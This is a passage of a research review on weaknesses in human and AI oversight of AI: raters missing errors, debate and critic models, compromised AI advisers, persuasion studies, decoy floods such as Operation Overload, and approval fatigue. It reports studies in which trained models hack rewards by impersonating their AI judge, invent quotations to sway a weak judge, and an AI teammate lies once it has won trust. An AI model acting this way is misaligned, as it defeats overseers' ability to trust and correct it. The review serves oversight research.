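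The critics have the stronger case on question answering. A developer who knew that the model could not see the evidence would fix that first, and the 2024 paper does not mention the shortened passages. But nobody disputes that the raters had the passage and approved many more of the wrong answers. The study is therefore good evidence that people can miss the errors of a model trained on a flawed reward, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such a model.

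The critics did not repeat the human study for the corrected run, so it is unclear whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong after training had become more convincing. A model could get better both at the task and at making its remaining mistakes convincing.

The criticism applies less to the programming result. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a cap on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

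### Current models and expert raters

Nobody appears to have repeated the part of the 2024 study that used human raters with a current model, or compared novices with specialists. Wen and colleagues list the narrow range of raters as a limitation.

The closest recent evidence comes from training with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, while a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided which solutions to reward. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, but the reward kept rising. Missing text cannot explain this, because the judge could read the whole problem and the whole solution. A third of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or another participant.

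A person would presumably notice a solution that includes its own verdict, so we can't use these results to estimate how many errors human raters would miss. AI judges have different weaknesses from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI evaluators preferred flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The new experiment does show that training can raise approval while lowering accuracy in a much stronger model than those of 2024, and without the errors found in the earlier code. The size of the effect with expert human raters is still unknown.

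### Critics that point out errors

One response to raters who miss errors is to give them software that looks for errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained at OpenAI to do this. It reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts of the answer that look faulty, and comments on each.

Training a critic on ratings has the same problem, because a rater may approve a critique that sounds clever but is wrong. To address this, the team had contractors plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and record them. When contractors later rated critiques of that code, they knew which bug a good critique had to mention. This gave them a partial answer key, though planted bugs differ from the ones models produce on their own.

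Contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in over 80% on code with planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. Those reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example, so experience and time evidently do not guarantee a good catch rate. However, the team notes that better reviewers surely exist and that some tasks required knowledge of particular software libraries.

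OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because only the 24% figure is limited to answers the critic had already flagged. Some raters may also have agreed with the critique because it was persuasive.

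The critic also reported bugs that do not exist, less often than an ordinary ChatGPT model asked for a critique but much more often than people, and it raised more trivial complaints. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more false ones, so a developer has to choose a balance. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance would produce the best training data. People working with the critic wrote more complete critiques than people alone and invented fewer problems than the critic alone. Contractors frequently deleted the critic's comments, which suggests they were not simply accepting them.

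False alarms matter more when expert time is scarce. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a newer design for mathematics in which one step proposes errors and another checks whether each is real. The design is meant to remove invalid solutions before they reach an expert while discarding very few valid ones. On three benchmarks, it removed more invalid solutions while staying within that limit on discarding valid ones, and training the checking step improved the results further.

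A single overall score can hide which errors a critic makes. Two AI reviewers can get the same score even if one exaggerates minor concerns and the other misses a flaw that any specialist would catch. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assess AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, therefore looks at each criticism separately.

A critic can also miss an error for the same reason that the first model made it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they tended to accept their own wrong answers when asked to check them. On average, they favoured their own answers more strongly when those answers were wrong than when they were right. If a developer uses the same model to write and criticise answers, raters may get no warning about the errors they most need to know about.

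### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to defend a lie than to refute one. In early experiments, debate helped judges when only the debaters could see a source text, but it did not consistently help otherwise.

The newest study with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), did not use a hidden text. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited 507 non-specialists across five experiments and arranged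 for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose a statement before and after reading a debate.

The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges heard from a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, whether it was true or false. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results favour debate, but not clearly. A group that starts at 41% could improve by guessing at random, so some of the gain may just be movement towards 50%. The debate group finished about nine points ahead of the single-adviser group, but the percentages imply 92 and 80 judges respectively, which puts the margin of error on that difference at roughly 15 points either way. The evidence is more convincing in a larger pool that adds people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. In this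 pool, 61.3% chose correctly after the debate.

Judges were still wrong about four times in ten. Those who reported at least 85% confidence made up just over a quarter of the pool, and one in four of them was wrong. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, but combining separate judgements in a vote weighted by confidence raised it to 65.3%.

The benefit did not reliably carry over to AI judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading both sides of the debates, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

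All of these debaters were following instructions, and nobody had trained them to win. Kenton and colleagues trained theirs in a mathematics experiment, adding a critic that argued against each solution and earned whatever reward the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it had declined without the critic.

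The critic had to convince the judge too, so training pushed it towards whatever the judge would accept. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote very long critiques and won almost every time. The team then capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because objecting brought a higher reward. When the team deliberately weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, though the solver also made accusations and wrote in capital letters.

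## Analysts whose AI adviser has been compromised

A critic that points out errors helps a rater only while its comments are trustworthy. Many analysts depend on similar software for most of their working day. An intelligence analyst opens the images that a program ranked highest, a radiologist sees a confidence score next to the scan, and a fraud investigator reads a summary before the documents and may not have time to read the documents. Someone who can influence those rankings, scores and summaries can influence analysts without contacting them.

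### From an altered input to a human decision

In an invented example, an analyst is searching satellite images for missile launchers, and the other side has changed the look of one launcher so that the software misclassifies it as a farm lorry. The software labels the vehicle "agricultural, 94%" and moves the image far down the queue. If the analyst opens the image anyway, the software adds a plausible justification, perhaps a heat map centred on the cargo bed and a sentence about the surrounding fields. The analyst then decides to go on to the next image.

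Ditz and colleagues warn of "deceptive epistemic access", in which an analyst may read everything on the screen correctly and still be badly informed. A compromised adviser barely needs to justify ranking an image low, since few people ask about an image they never saw.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes an attacker who leaves the input and the model's answer alone and changes only how the software explains an answer that is already wrong. Its examples are a clinic's decision tool, where central settings control the style of the explanations, and a financial assistant whose text passes through other software before reaching the screen. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal such an attack, because the accuracy does not change.

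### How an explanation can hide the error

Image classifiers often come with explanation maps, which colour the parts of a picture that mattered most to the classifier's answer. McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) note in *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* that people generally cannot tell when someone has altered an image to fool a classifier, so they rely on these maps to reveal the change. A map can reveal an attack if it highlights something that makes no sense for the object in the picture.

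The paper illustrates the problem with two adversarial images. The map for one reveals the class the attacker wanted the classifier to report. For the other, the attacker has also manipulated the map, and it no longer shows that class. An analyst who opens the second image sees nothing suspicious in its map and has less reason to doubt the label.

This is possible because the software calculates both the label and the map from the same pixels. Many slightly different images produce the same wrong label but different maps, so an attacker can look for one whose map doesn't look suspicious. In 2019 work that McCoppin and colleagues build on, researchers changed a classifier's explanations without changing its answers.

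The manipulation removes most of the map's value as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maps look normal for 95% of honest images and 20% of crudely altered ones. A normal-looking map then cuts the odds of an attack almost fivefold. If the attacker can make 95% of the altered images produce normal-looking maps too, a normal map no longer changes the odds. An analyst who does not know about the manipulation will still feel reassured, and may be more confident in the wrong label than if there had been no map.

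McCoppin and colleagues suggest comparing the classifier's map with a model of where people would look in the same picture, since a mismatch could indicate tampering. They also point out that attackers can fool models of human attention. Their paper is a short research agenda that describes a prototype tool for sorting clean images from tampered ones. It shows that an explanation can conceal an attack, but it has no results from human participants, so it doesn't show how often analysts would be deceived.

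### Why obvious errors limit an attack

Analysts use the same software repeatedly and learn from the results. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025), a position paper, argues that this changes how we should expect attackers to behave. People trust an AI system more when they see it get things right, and a few conspicuous errors make them hesitate to use it again. An attack that causes many obvious errors therefore limits its own effect, because the attacker can't reach analysts through a system they have stopped using.

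The paper turns this into a simple model. After each task, the person's reliance on the AI becomes

*α* × (old reliance) + (1 − *α*) × (latest impression of the AI)

where *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. If reliance is above a threshold, the person follows the AI on the next task. Otherwise they use their own judgement. Let *e*<sub>A</sub> be the error rate of the AI under attack, *e*<sub>M</sub> its ordinary error rate and *e*<sub>H</sub> the person's. If the attacker strikes once in *n* tasks, the average error rate is

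- (*e*<sub>A</sub> + (*n* − 1)*e*<sub>H</sub>) / *n* for an attack on the first task, after which the person stops following the AI
- (*e*<sub>A</sub> + (*n* − 1)*e*<sub>M</sub>) / *n* for an attack on the last task, before which the person has followed the AI throughout

The table applies the paper's formulas to ten tasks, assuming an attacked output is always wrong. The middle column uses the error rates from the paper's simulation, and the right column swaps them.

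| Average error rate | Person errs on 10% of tasks, AI on 20% | Person errs on 20% of tasks, AI on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20% | 10% |
| Attack on the first task only | 19% | 28% |
| Attack on the last task only | 28% | 19% |
| Attacks on the first and last tasks, with trust returning after the fourth | 33% | 31% |

When the person is a better judge than the AI, an early error gains the attacker nothing. It even helps the person slightly, because they stop following the AI's advice. The attacker does much better by letting the AI give good advice until the person trusts it, then using that trust to mislead them on one decision. In the paper's simulation of ten tasks, two attacks did more damage than any larger number, and they worked best with accurate advice in between. The most worrying errors are therefore rare and well timed, and a long record of good advice does little to rule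 them out.

In the right-hand column, where the AI is the better judge, the early and obvious error does more harm than the late one. It raises the error rate by 18 percentage points, and half of that increase comes from the nine tasks the attacker never touched, because the person rejects good advice. Fan and colleagues mention drivers who keep overriding a car's correct decisions after an attack, but their analysis concentrates on attackers who want to keep people's trust. An attacker who wants a hospital or an army to abandon a sound system wants the tampering to be discovered. A believable rumour of tampering might work just as well.

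The paper offers little new evidence for these arguments. It cites earlier studies for the claim that trust follows accuracy, then builds that claim into the simulation as a rule, so the simulation cannot confirm it. The study had no human participants. The formula for a single early attack assumes that trust never returns, but the case for two spaced attacks depends on trust returning. The model also assumes that attacks never affect the person's own judgement, which is roughly right for most altered photographs but not for persuasive text.

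The authors also searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors. They filtered titles and abstracts by keyword and similarity before checking any by hand, so they may have missed some. Research on how people use AI advice also tends to appear outside the literature on adversarial examples, under other names.

### Automation bias without an attacker

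Experiments with ordinary, fallible AI show how much an attacker could gain from automation bias alone. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could revise their answer after seeing an AI's suggestion. Those with no experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion 40.2% of the time, against 32.3% for those with experience. Text explanations misled the inexperienced group most, at 73.3%, while bar charts misled the experienced group most, at 59.0%. The experienced group was also slightly less likely to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong (47.1%, against 51.0%), so experience did not simply make people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

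*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions shown with an explanation. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

Explanations sometimes help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. The paper attributes much of an explanation's potential value to information in the material that people would otherwise not use. Explanations are therefore worth keeping, although their value also gives attackers a reason to tamper with them.

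### Experiments with deliberately misleading advice

The first of the larger experiments on deceptive explanations used GPT-3, a model that is now very old. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw GPT-3's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it.

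A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Some of these explanations used a true or plausible fact that did not support the conclusion, such as a real-sounding bus tour as proof of an invented event. People found false headlines less believable when the explanation was illogical. But those who rated themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, more likely to believe a false one after a deceptive explanation.

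The trivia results need more caution because one of the paper's printed examples is mislabeled. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

Fan and colleagues used a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, and exam questions from many subjects. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with the AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer on a seven-point scale and gave their main reason for the rating. About 65% of the time, that reason was the explanation. Among those ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

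That comparison leaves out people who relied on what they already knew. They did trust wrong answers less, rating them 4.47 on average against 5.76 for correct ones. On easy questions, wrong answers scored 3.69 and correct ones 4.98, but on hard questions people trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. People also trusted wrong answers more in medicine and biology (5.10, against 4.76 for correct ones), but they were clearly more suspicious of wrong answers in mathematics, history and law. The most convincing explanations tended to combine a neutral tone with statistics, citations or formulas, while flattery and sympathy generally worked less well.

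Analysts mostly need help with hard questions, so the reversal is worrying. However, participants only rated their trust and did not have to answer the questions themselves. Nobody saw an answer without an explanation, either, so the study cannot show how many extra mistakes the explanations would cause. The authors also report that trust fell after a run of attacks that participants had "detected", but they counted any low trust rating as a detection. Some of that pattern may only reflect participants who were suspicious throughout.

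The better experiment on accuracy is a quiz that Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) describe in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 888 people to answer ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a partner who pushed them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

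| Partner | Quiz takers chose the right answer when the partner argued for it | Quiz takers chose the wrong answer when the partner argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

These percentages include choices that people would have made anyway, since people working alone got about three in ten answers wrong. When human partners argued for wrong answers, accuracy was 62.4%, or 7.8 points lower than when people worked alone. Claude was more persuasive than the human partners, raising accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowering it when it argued for wrong ones. But Claude's influence declined over the ten questions and the human partners' did not, which fits the idea that people trust an adviser less once they catch it giving bad advice.

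*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker that tries to manage this decline. Twenty-five teams of three students played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI teammate. After discussing each question, the team divided points among the players, including the AI, according to how much it trusted each answer, and scored the points it had given to correct answers. For the first ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. It then secretly worked against the team, deciding when to lie by predicting how much the students would still trust it. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the team's strongest player.

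Teams gave the AI's advice less weight as it made more mistakes, but both versions of the attack still lowered their scores. The damage estimate compares each team's later rounds with its own first ten, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams whose AI was never compromised. The students also learned the correct answer after every round, whereas an intelligence analyst may wait months to find out whether a judgement was right, or never find out. Errors that nobody discovers do not lead analysts to rely less on the AI, so they do not limit the attack's damage.

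### AI persuaders against debaters and canvassers

An AI adviser that can hold a conversation has more ways to defend a wrong answer than one that only attaches a paragraph of explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive conversational AI has become, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Much of the work came from the UK AI Security Institute.

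In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or one of several AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. To give the human persuaders a fair chance, the researchers offered most groups of them prizes of up to £1,000.

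| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on attitudes, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they chose | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
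| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with access to the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI moved attitudes by roughly 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Coaching had no statistically significant effect on the debaters' results.

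The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups, more claims went with more persuasion. The study did not vary the number of claims separately, so this is good but indirect evidence that the AI led because it made more claims.

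In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

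### How similar is a reviewer's position?

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems could use persuasion on the people who audit them, but they did not test it. Their participants were giving opinions on policy questions that have no answer key. They had no file to consult, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. A trained reviewer has the scan, the code or the transaction record, usually knows the subject, and may have to defend the decision later. Thirteen points on an opinion scale therefore cannot be read as a 13-point rise in false approvals. The quiz is closer to a reviewer's task, because it had right answers and paid for them, and there most people resisted the wrong answer even when Claude argued for it. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a much weaker model than those in the newer study.)

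Holding evidence helps only if the reviewer checks the adviser's claims against it, and the persuasion study gives some reason for concern that reviewers won't. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A reviewer could look the claims up, but 37 claims in 14 minutes leaves less than 25 seconds for each. Knowing more about the issue beforehand narrowed the AI's lead over human persuaders only from 7.0 points to 5.4, although the participants were members of the public, not specialists.

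An organisation could limit how much its AI adviser writes and how fast. Such limits removed the AI's advantage over the debaters, but they would still leave an adviser about as persuasive as a coached debating champion. The effect fades over several months, but that helps little here because a reviewer persuaded for fifteen minutes has time to approve the item.

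## Fact-checkers and security analysts flooded with false leads

The attacks described so far make a reviewer misjudge an item. An adversary can also keep the reviewer from reaching the item at all, by sending more false leads than anyone has time to check. A false lead can work even if it fools no one for long, because ruling it out takes time. European fact-checkers have faced a campaign of this kind since 2023. Security analysts face a similar overload, although most of it isn't caused by an adversary.

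### How decoys crowd out real threats

In a hypothetical example, a team can read 100 items a day. Only 80 arrive, so it reads them all, including four real threats. An adversary then adds 320 plausible decoys, and the team can read only a quarter of the 400 items. If it cannot tell which items deserve attention first, it will read an average of one of the four threats a day. It will read none of them on about 31% of days and all four on about one day in 270. The team can miss threats this way even if it correctly judges every item it reads.

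Once there are at least 20 decoys, enough to use up the team's spare capacity, the chance that the team reads any particular item is 100 / (80 + *D*), where *D* is the number of decoys. That chance falls to 50% with 120 decoys and to 5% with 1,920. Each further decoy lowers it by less than the one before, but this matters little to an adversary whose software writes decoys for almost nothing.

Ranking items by priority can help a lot. Suppose software marks 90% of real threats and 10% of ordinary harmless items as high priority, and the team reads those first. How much this helps depends on what share of the decoys the software also marks as high priority.

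| Share of decoys marked high priority | Size of the high-priority pile | Real threats the team can expect to read |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 3.7 of 4 |
| 50% | 171 | 2.1 of 4 |
| 90% | 299 | 1.2 of 4 |
| No ranking | – | 1.0 of 4 |

The flood hardly matters if the software recognises most decoys. But if it ranks them as highly as real threats, the team does only a little better than it would by reading items at random, because the software still sets aside the ordinary harmless ones.

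The example so far assumes that every item takes equally long to read. Suppose the team has 480 minutes a day and needs 4.8 minutes to read an ordinary item but only one minute to dismiss a decoy. It gets through 68% of the pile instead of 25%. At 18 seconds per decoy, it gets through the whole pile. An adversary therefore has good reason to make decoys slow to dismiss, and the defenders' best response may be to learn to recognise them quickly.

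### Making the software ask for help

Many organisations let software handle the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a person. *DDoD* (Tag, van Berkel and colleagues, 2022) describes how an adversary could exploit this arrangement with an attack called "dual denial of decision" because it uses up machine and human resources together.

In a sponge attack, someone crafts an input that makes a model do far more computation than usual. In one demonstration, researchers increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Capping the number of requests does not stop a sponge attack, because the attack needs no extra requests.

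An adversary can also use up human reviewers' time by lowering the classifier's confidence. The adversary alters an item just enough to make its classification uncertain, rather than wrong. The software then refers it to a person, who receives an unclear item with a low-confidence verdict. The attack depends on this referral step, which is normally a sensible precaution. An organisation can add computing power fairly easily, but not trained staff.

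The paper applies the idea to several workplaces. Automated passport gates could send so many travellers to staffed desks that officers are unavailable elsewhere. In an emergency loan programme, doubtful applications could occupy the assessors while urgent ones wait.

Tag and colleagues invented these scenarios and ran no experiment. They list how vulnerable such teams are as a question for future research. But they cite earlier work in which people's performance declined significantly over tasks lasting 30 to 60 minutes, so an attack might not need to last long.

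They suggest monitoring workload and stress with sensors, giving overloaded staff more help from the AI, and mixing in "golden questions", which are items with known answers used to check whether someone is still judging well. More help from the AI seems the weakest of these, because the AI would be under attack at the same time.

### Operation Overload

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, floods newsrooms and fact-checkers with invented stories and asks them to find out whether the stories are true. The Finnish software company CheckFirst and the London nonprofit Reset Tech, which investigated the campaign together, gave it that name. Other researchers call it Matryoshka, a name that first referred to its activity on the social network X.

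For *Operation Overload*, Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues (2024) collected 221 emails sent to 20 organisations, the oldest from August 2023. The senders posed as concerned citizens. They wrote from Monday to Friday, except on the main Western bank holidays. A network of fake accounts on X also targeted more than 800 organisations, often with similar requests.

The stories came as videos with the logos of real broadcasters, screenshots of articles that no newspaper had published, and doctored photographs of graffiti. In one video, supposedly from Al Jazeera, a Ukrainian refugee set fire to a DNA testing centre after learning that he was only 8% Ukrainian. A fact-checker would probably soon realise the story was false, but would still have to confirm that Al Jazeera never broadcast it. The operators often told one story in several formats and posted it on Telegram, X and sympathetic websites,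 so that anyone checking it would find it in many places. This repetition made the story seem more urgent and gave fact-checkers more material to trace.

The operators also wanted publicity. In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV answered one of the emails with an assessment of the stories. The sender thanked the outlet and asked whether as many people as possible could see its work. An article that debunks a story also spreads it, so the campaign can take up time and win new readers even when fact-checkers correctly identify a fake.

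Exposure did not stop the operators. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* (2024), a September update, reports that they had turned to the American presidential election. The investigators' third report, which CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* summarises, covers the following months and documents more than 700 emails and nearly 600 separate fakes, in which the operators used the identities of over 180 people and institutions.

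AI tools helped to make most of the newer fakes. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports 587 of them in eight months. The researchers attribute the increase to free consumer tools. The first investigation had found just over 250 fakes from August 2023 to April 2024, so monthly output rose from about 28 to 73, although part of the increase may be because investigators knew by then where to look. Other campaigns use AI tools too. The European Union's diplomatic service found them in one in four of the 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation it detected in 2025 (EEAS, 2026).

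The campaign was still running in November 2026. The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* describes fake news videos and newspaper front pages that blamed Spain's economic troubles on support for Ukraine. According to Jauns.lv's *Viltus ekspertu citāti un zagti mediju logo*, a Latvian news report, the EU's diplomatic service considers the operation aligned with Russian interests but has not identified who runs it.

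### What the flood cost its targets

The available evidence on how much time false leads take up is indirect. For a sample of about 50 fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and by news outlets reporting on their work, or about five per fake. They expect the total for all the fakes to be at least two or three times higher. Some stories attracted dozens of articles, so fact-checkers were clearly repeating one another's work. But a count of articles leaves out the emails that people investigated without publishing anything, the hours each article took, and what its author would otherwise have checked.

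SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* includes accounts from some people who received the emails. At Faktograf in Croatia, staff thought the first few were genuine enquiries. Darvin Murić of Raskrinkavanje in Montenegro regretted every minute spent on them, though the emails did not disrupt the newsroom as a whole. Vesna Radojević of Raskrikavanje in Serbia noticed that the emails all looked alike, with many links, attached photographs and words such as "scandal" and "shock".

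Fact-checkers warned one another, and the emails soon lost much of their effect. In the invented example, this is like cutting the time spent on each decoy to a few seconds. However, these are only a few accounts, from organisations in a well-connected profession. Jordi Ilić of Faktograf pointed out that other newsrooms also receive the material and may not realise what it is. Radojević worried that after months of harmless emails, somebody might click on a link that installs spyware.

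The operators have since made their emails harder to dismiss by impersonating people fact-checkers know. On 30 June 2026, the Italian fact-checking site BUTAC received a request for help in the name of Lars Wienand, who heads verification at the German news site T-Online. BUTAC's *Strategie filorusse* (2026) describes wanting to open it at once because the name was familiar. Two more emails arrived within hours, apparently from Antibot4Navalny, the activist researchers who had first exposed the campaign on X. The only sign that the Wienand email was fake was the sender's address, a jumble of letters and numbers at Gmail. If fact-checkers have to verify every message from a colleague, their warnings to each other will spread more slowly.

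The campaign has had much less success with the public. *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, examined about 300 accounts from the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the sampled posts, up from 20% in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. Few real users seemed to engage with the rest. These figures don't measure how much of the fact-checkers' time the campaign took, since a fact-checker can lose an hour to an emailed story that nobody else sees.

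ISD recommends reporting on the campaign only if it gains a real audience, changes its tactics, or leaves enough data to reveal patterns that help people detect it. CheckFirst asks journalists who do cover a fake to explain the campaign behind it. Both suggestions would deny the operators some publicity, and ISD's would also save work. But a fact-checker who routinely ignores a certain kind of email may eventually ignore a genuine one.

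### Alert fatigue in security teams

In a security operations centre, analysts monitor an organisation's computers and networks. Detection software raises alerts, and the analysts decide which to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 works on how AI could help with this. In one large centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

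If one alert in 10,000 matters, 100,000 alerts contain ten that matter. A filter that kept all ten and let through 1% of the harmless alerts would still leave analysts with about 1,000 false alarms. When attacks are this rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity, or relying on the scores their tools provide. The result is alert fatigue. More alerts go uninvestigated, and decisions get worse as a shift goes on, though the evidence for worsening decisions comes mainly from analysts' own impressions. *CORTEX* (2025) illustrates the danger with the breach at the American retailer Target, which happened despite warnings from a vendor's software.

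These teams can be overloaded even without an attack, since most of the noise comes from their own detection rules, which engineers set to miss as little as possible. But a harmless backup job that triggers alerts won't change to evade a filter, whereas an adversary can study the filter and change the decoys. Success against ordinary overload is therefore weak evidence that a defence would work against a deliberate flood.

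Some systems have shown impressive results against ordinary overload. DeepCASE, which groups related alerts so that analysts can judge a whole cluster at once, reduced their workload by about 90% in its own evaluation. Another system cut false alarms by 53%. But only nine of the review's 87 core studies used evidence from real alerts or working centres, and the others relied on public test data, simulations or small samples. The reviewers disclose that they co-wrote four of the nine.

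Tests against an adversary who adapts are rarer still, especially for software that ranks alerts or uses language models. One exception is R-CAID, which looks for attacks in records of what programs did on a computer. It scored a random attack above random harmless activity 99% of the time in ordinary tests and 94% of the time against attackers who knew how it worked. Those attackers were trying to make an attack look harmless, whereas someone planning a flood would make harmless activity look like an attack. That could defeat the ranking just as well.

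Filters that learn from analysts can also develop blind spots that an attacker controls, as Ndichu and colleagues warn. For example, an attacker might keep triggering the same harmless alert until the analysts or the software start to suppress it, and then hide a real attack behind it. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, because they read log entries and other records that an attacker may be able to write to.

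AI assistance also takes time. The reviewers propose calculating the ratio of the time an investigation takes by hand to the time it takes with AI, including the time people spend checking the software's output and switching between tasks. In a hypothetical example, an investigation that takes ten minutes by hand takes 7.5 minutes with AI, four of them spent on checking, so the ratio is 1.33. If misleading alerts double the checking time, the investigation takes 11.5 minutes with AI and the ratio falls to 0.87, meaning the analysts would be faster without it.

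### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents also generate many requests for people to review. A coding agent may ask for permission before it runs a command, changes a file or connects to a website. Someone who gets hundreds of these requests, nearly all harmless, may start approving them without reading them, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

The share of requests that people approve is hard to interpret as a measure of this. In an invented example, an agent sends each of two people 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful.

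| | Reads every request | Rejects one in twenty at random |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 9 or 10 |
| Expected catch rate | 100% | 5% |

Both approve 95% of requests. Because 99% of the requests are harmless, even a careful person has to approve most of them, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that anyone has stopped paying attention. A lower rate does not prove that people are catching the harmful ones either. Response times can help show whether people are paying attention, although an experienced programmer may have good reason to approve a familiar command in a second.

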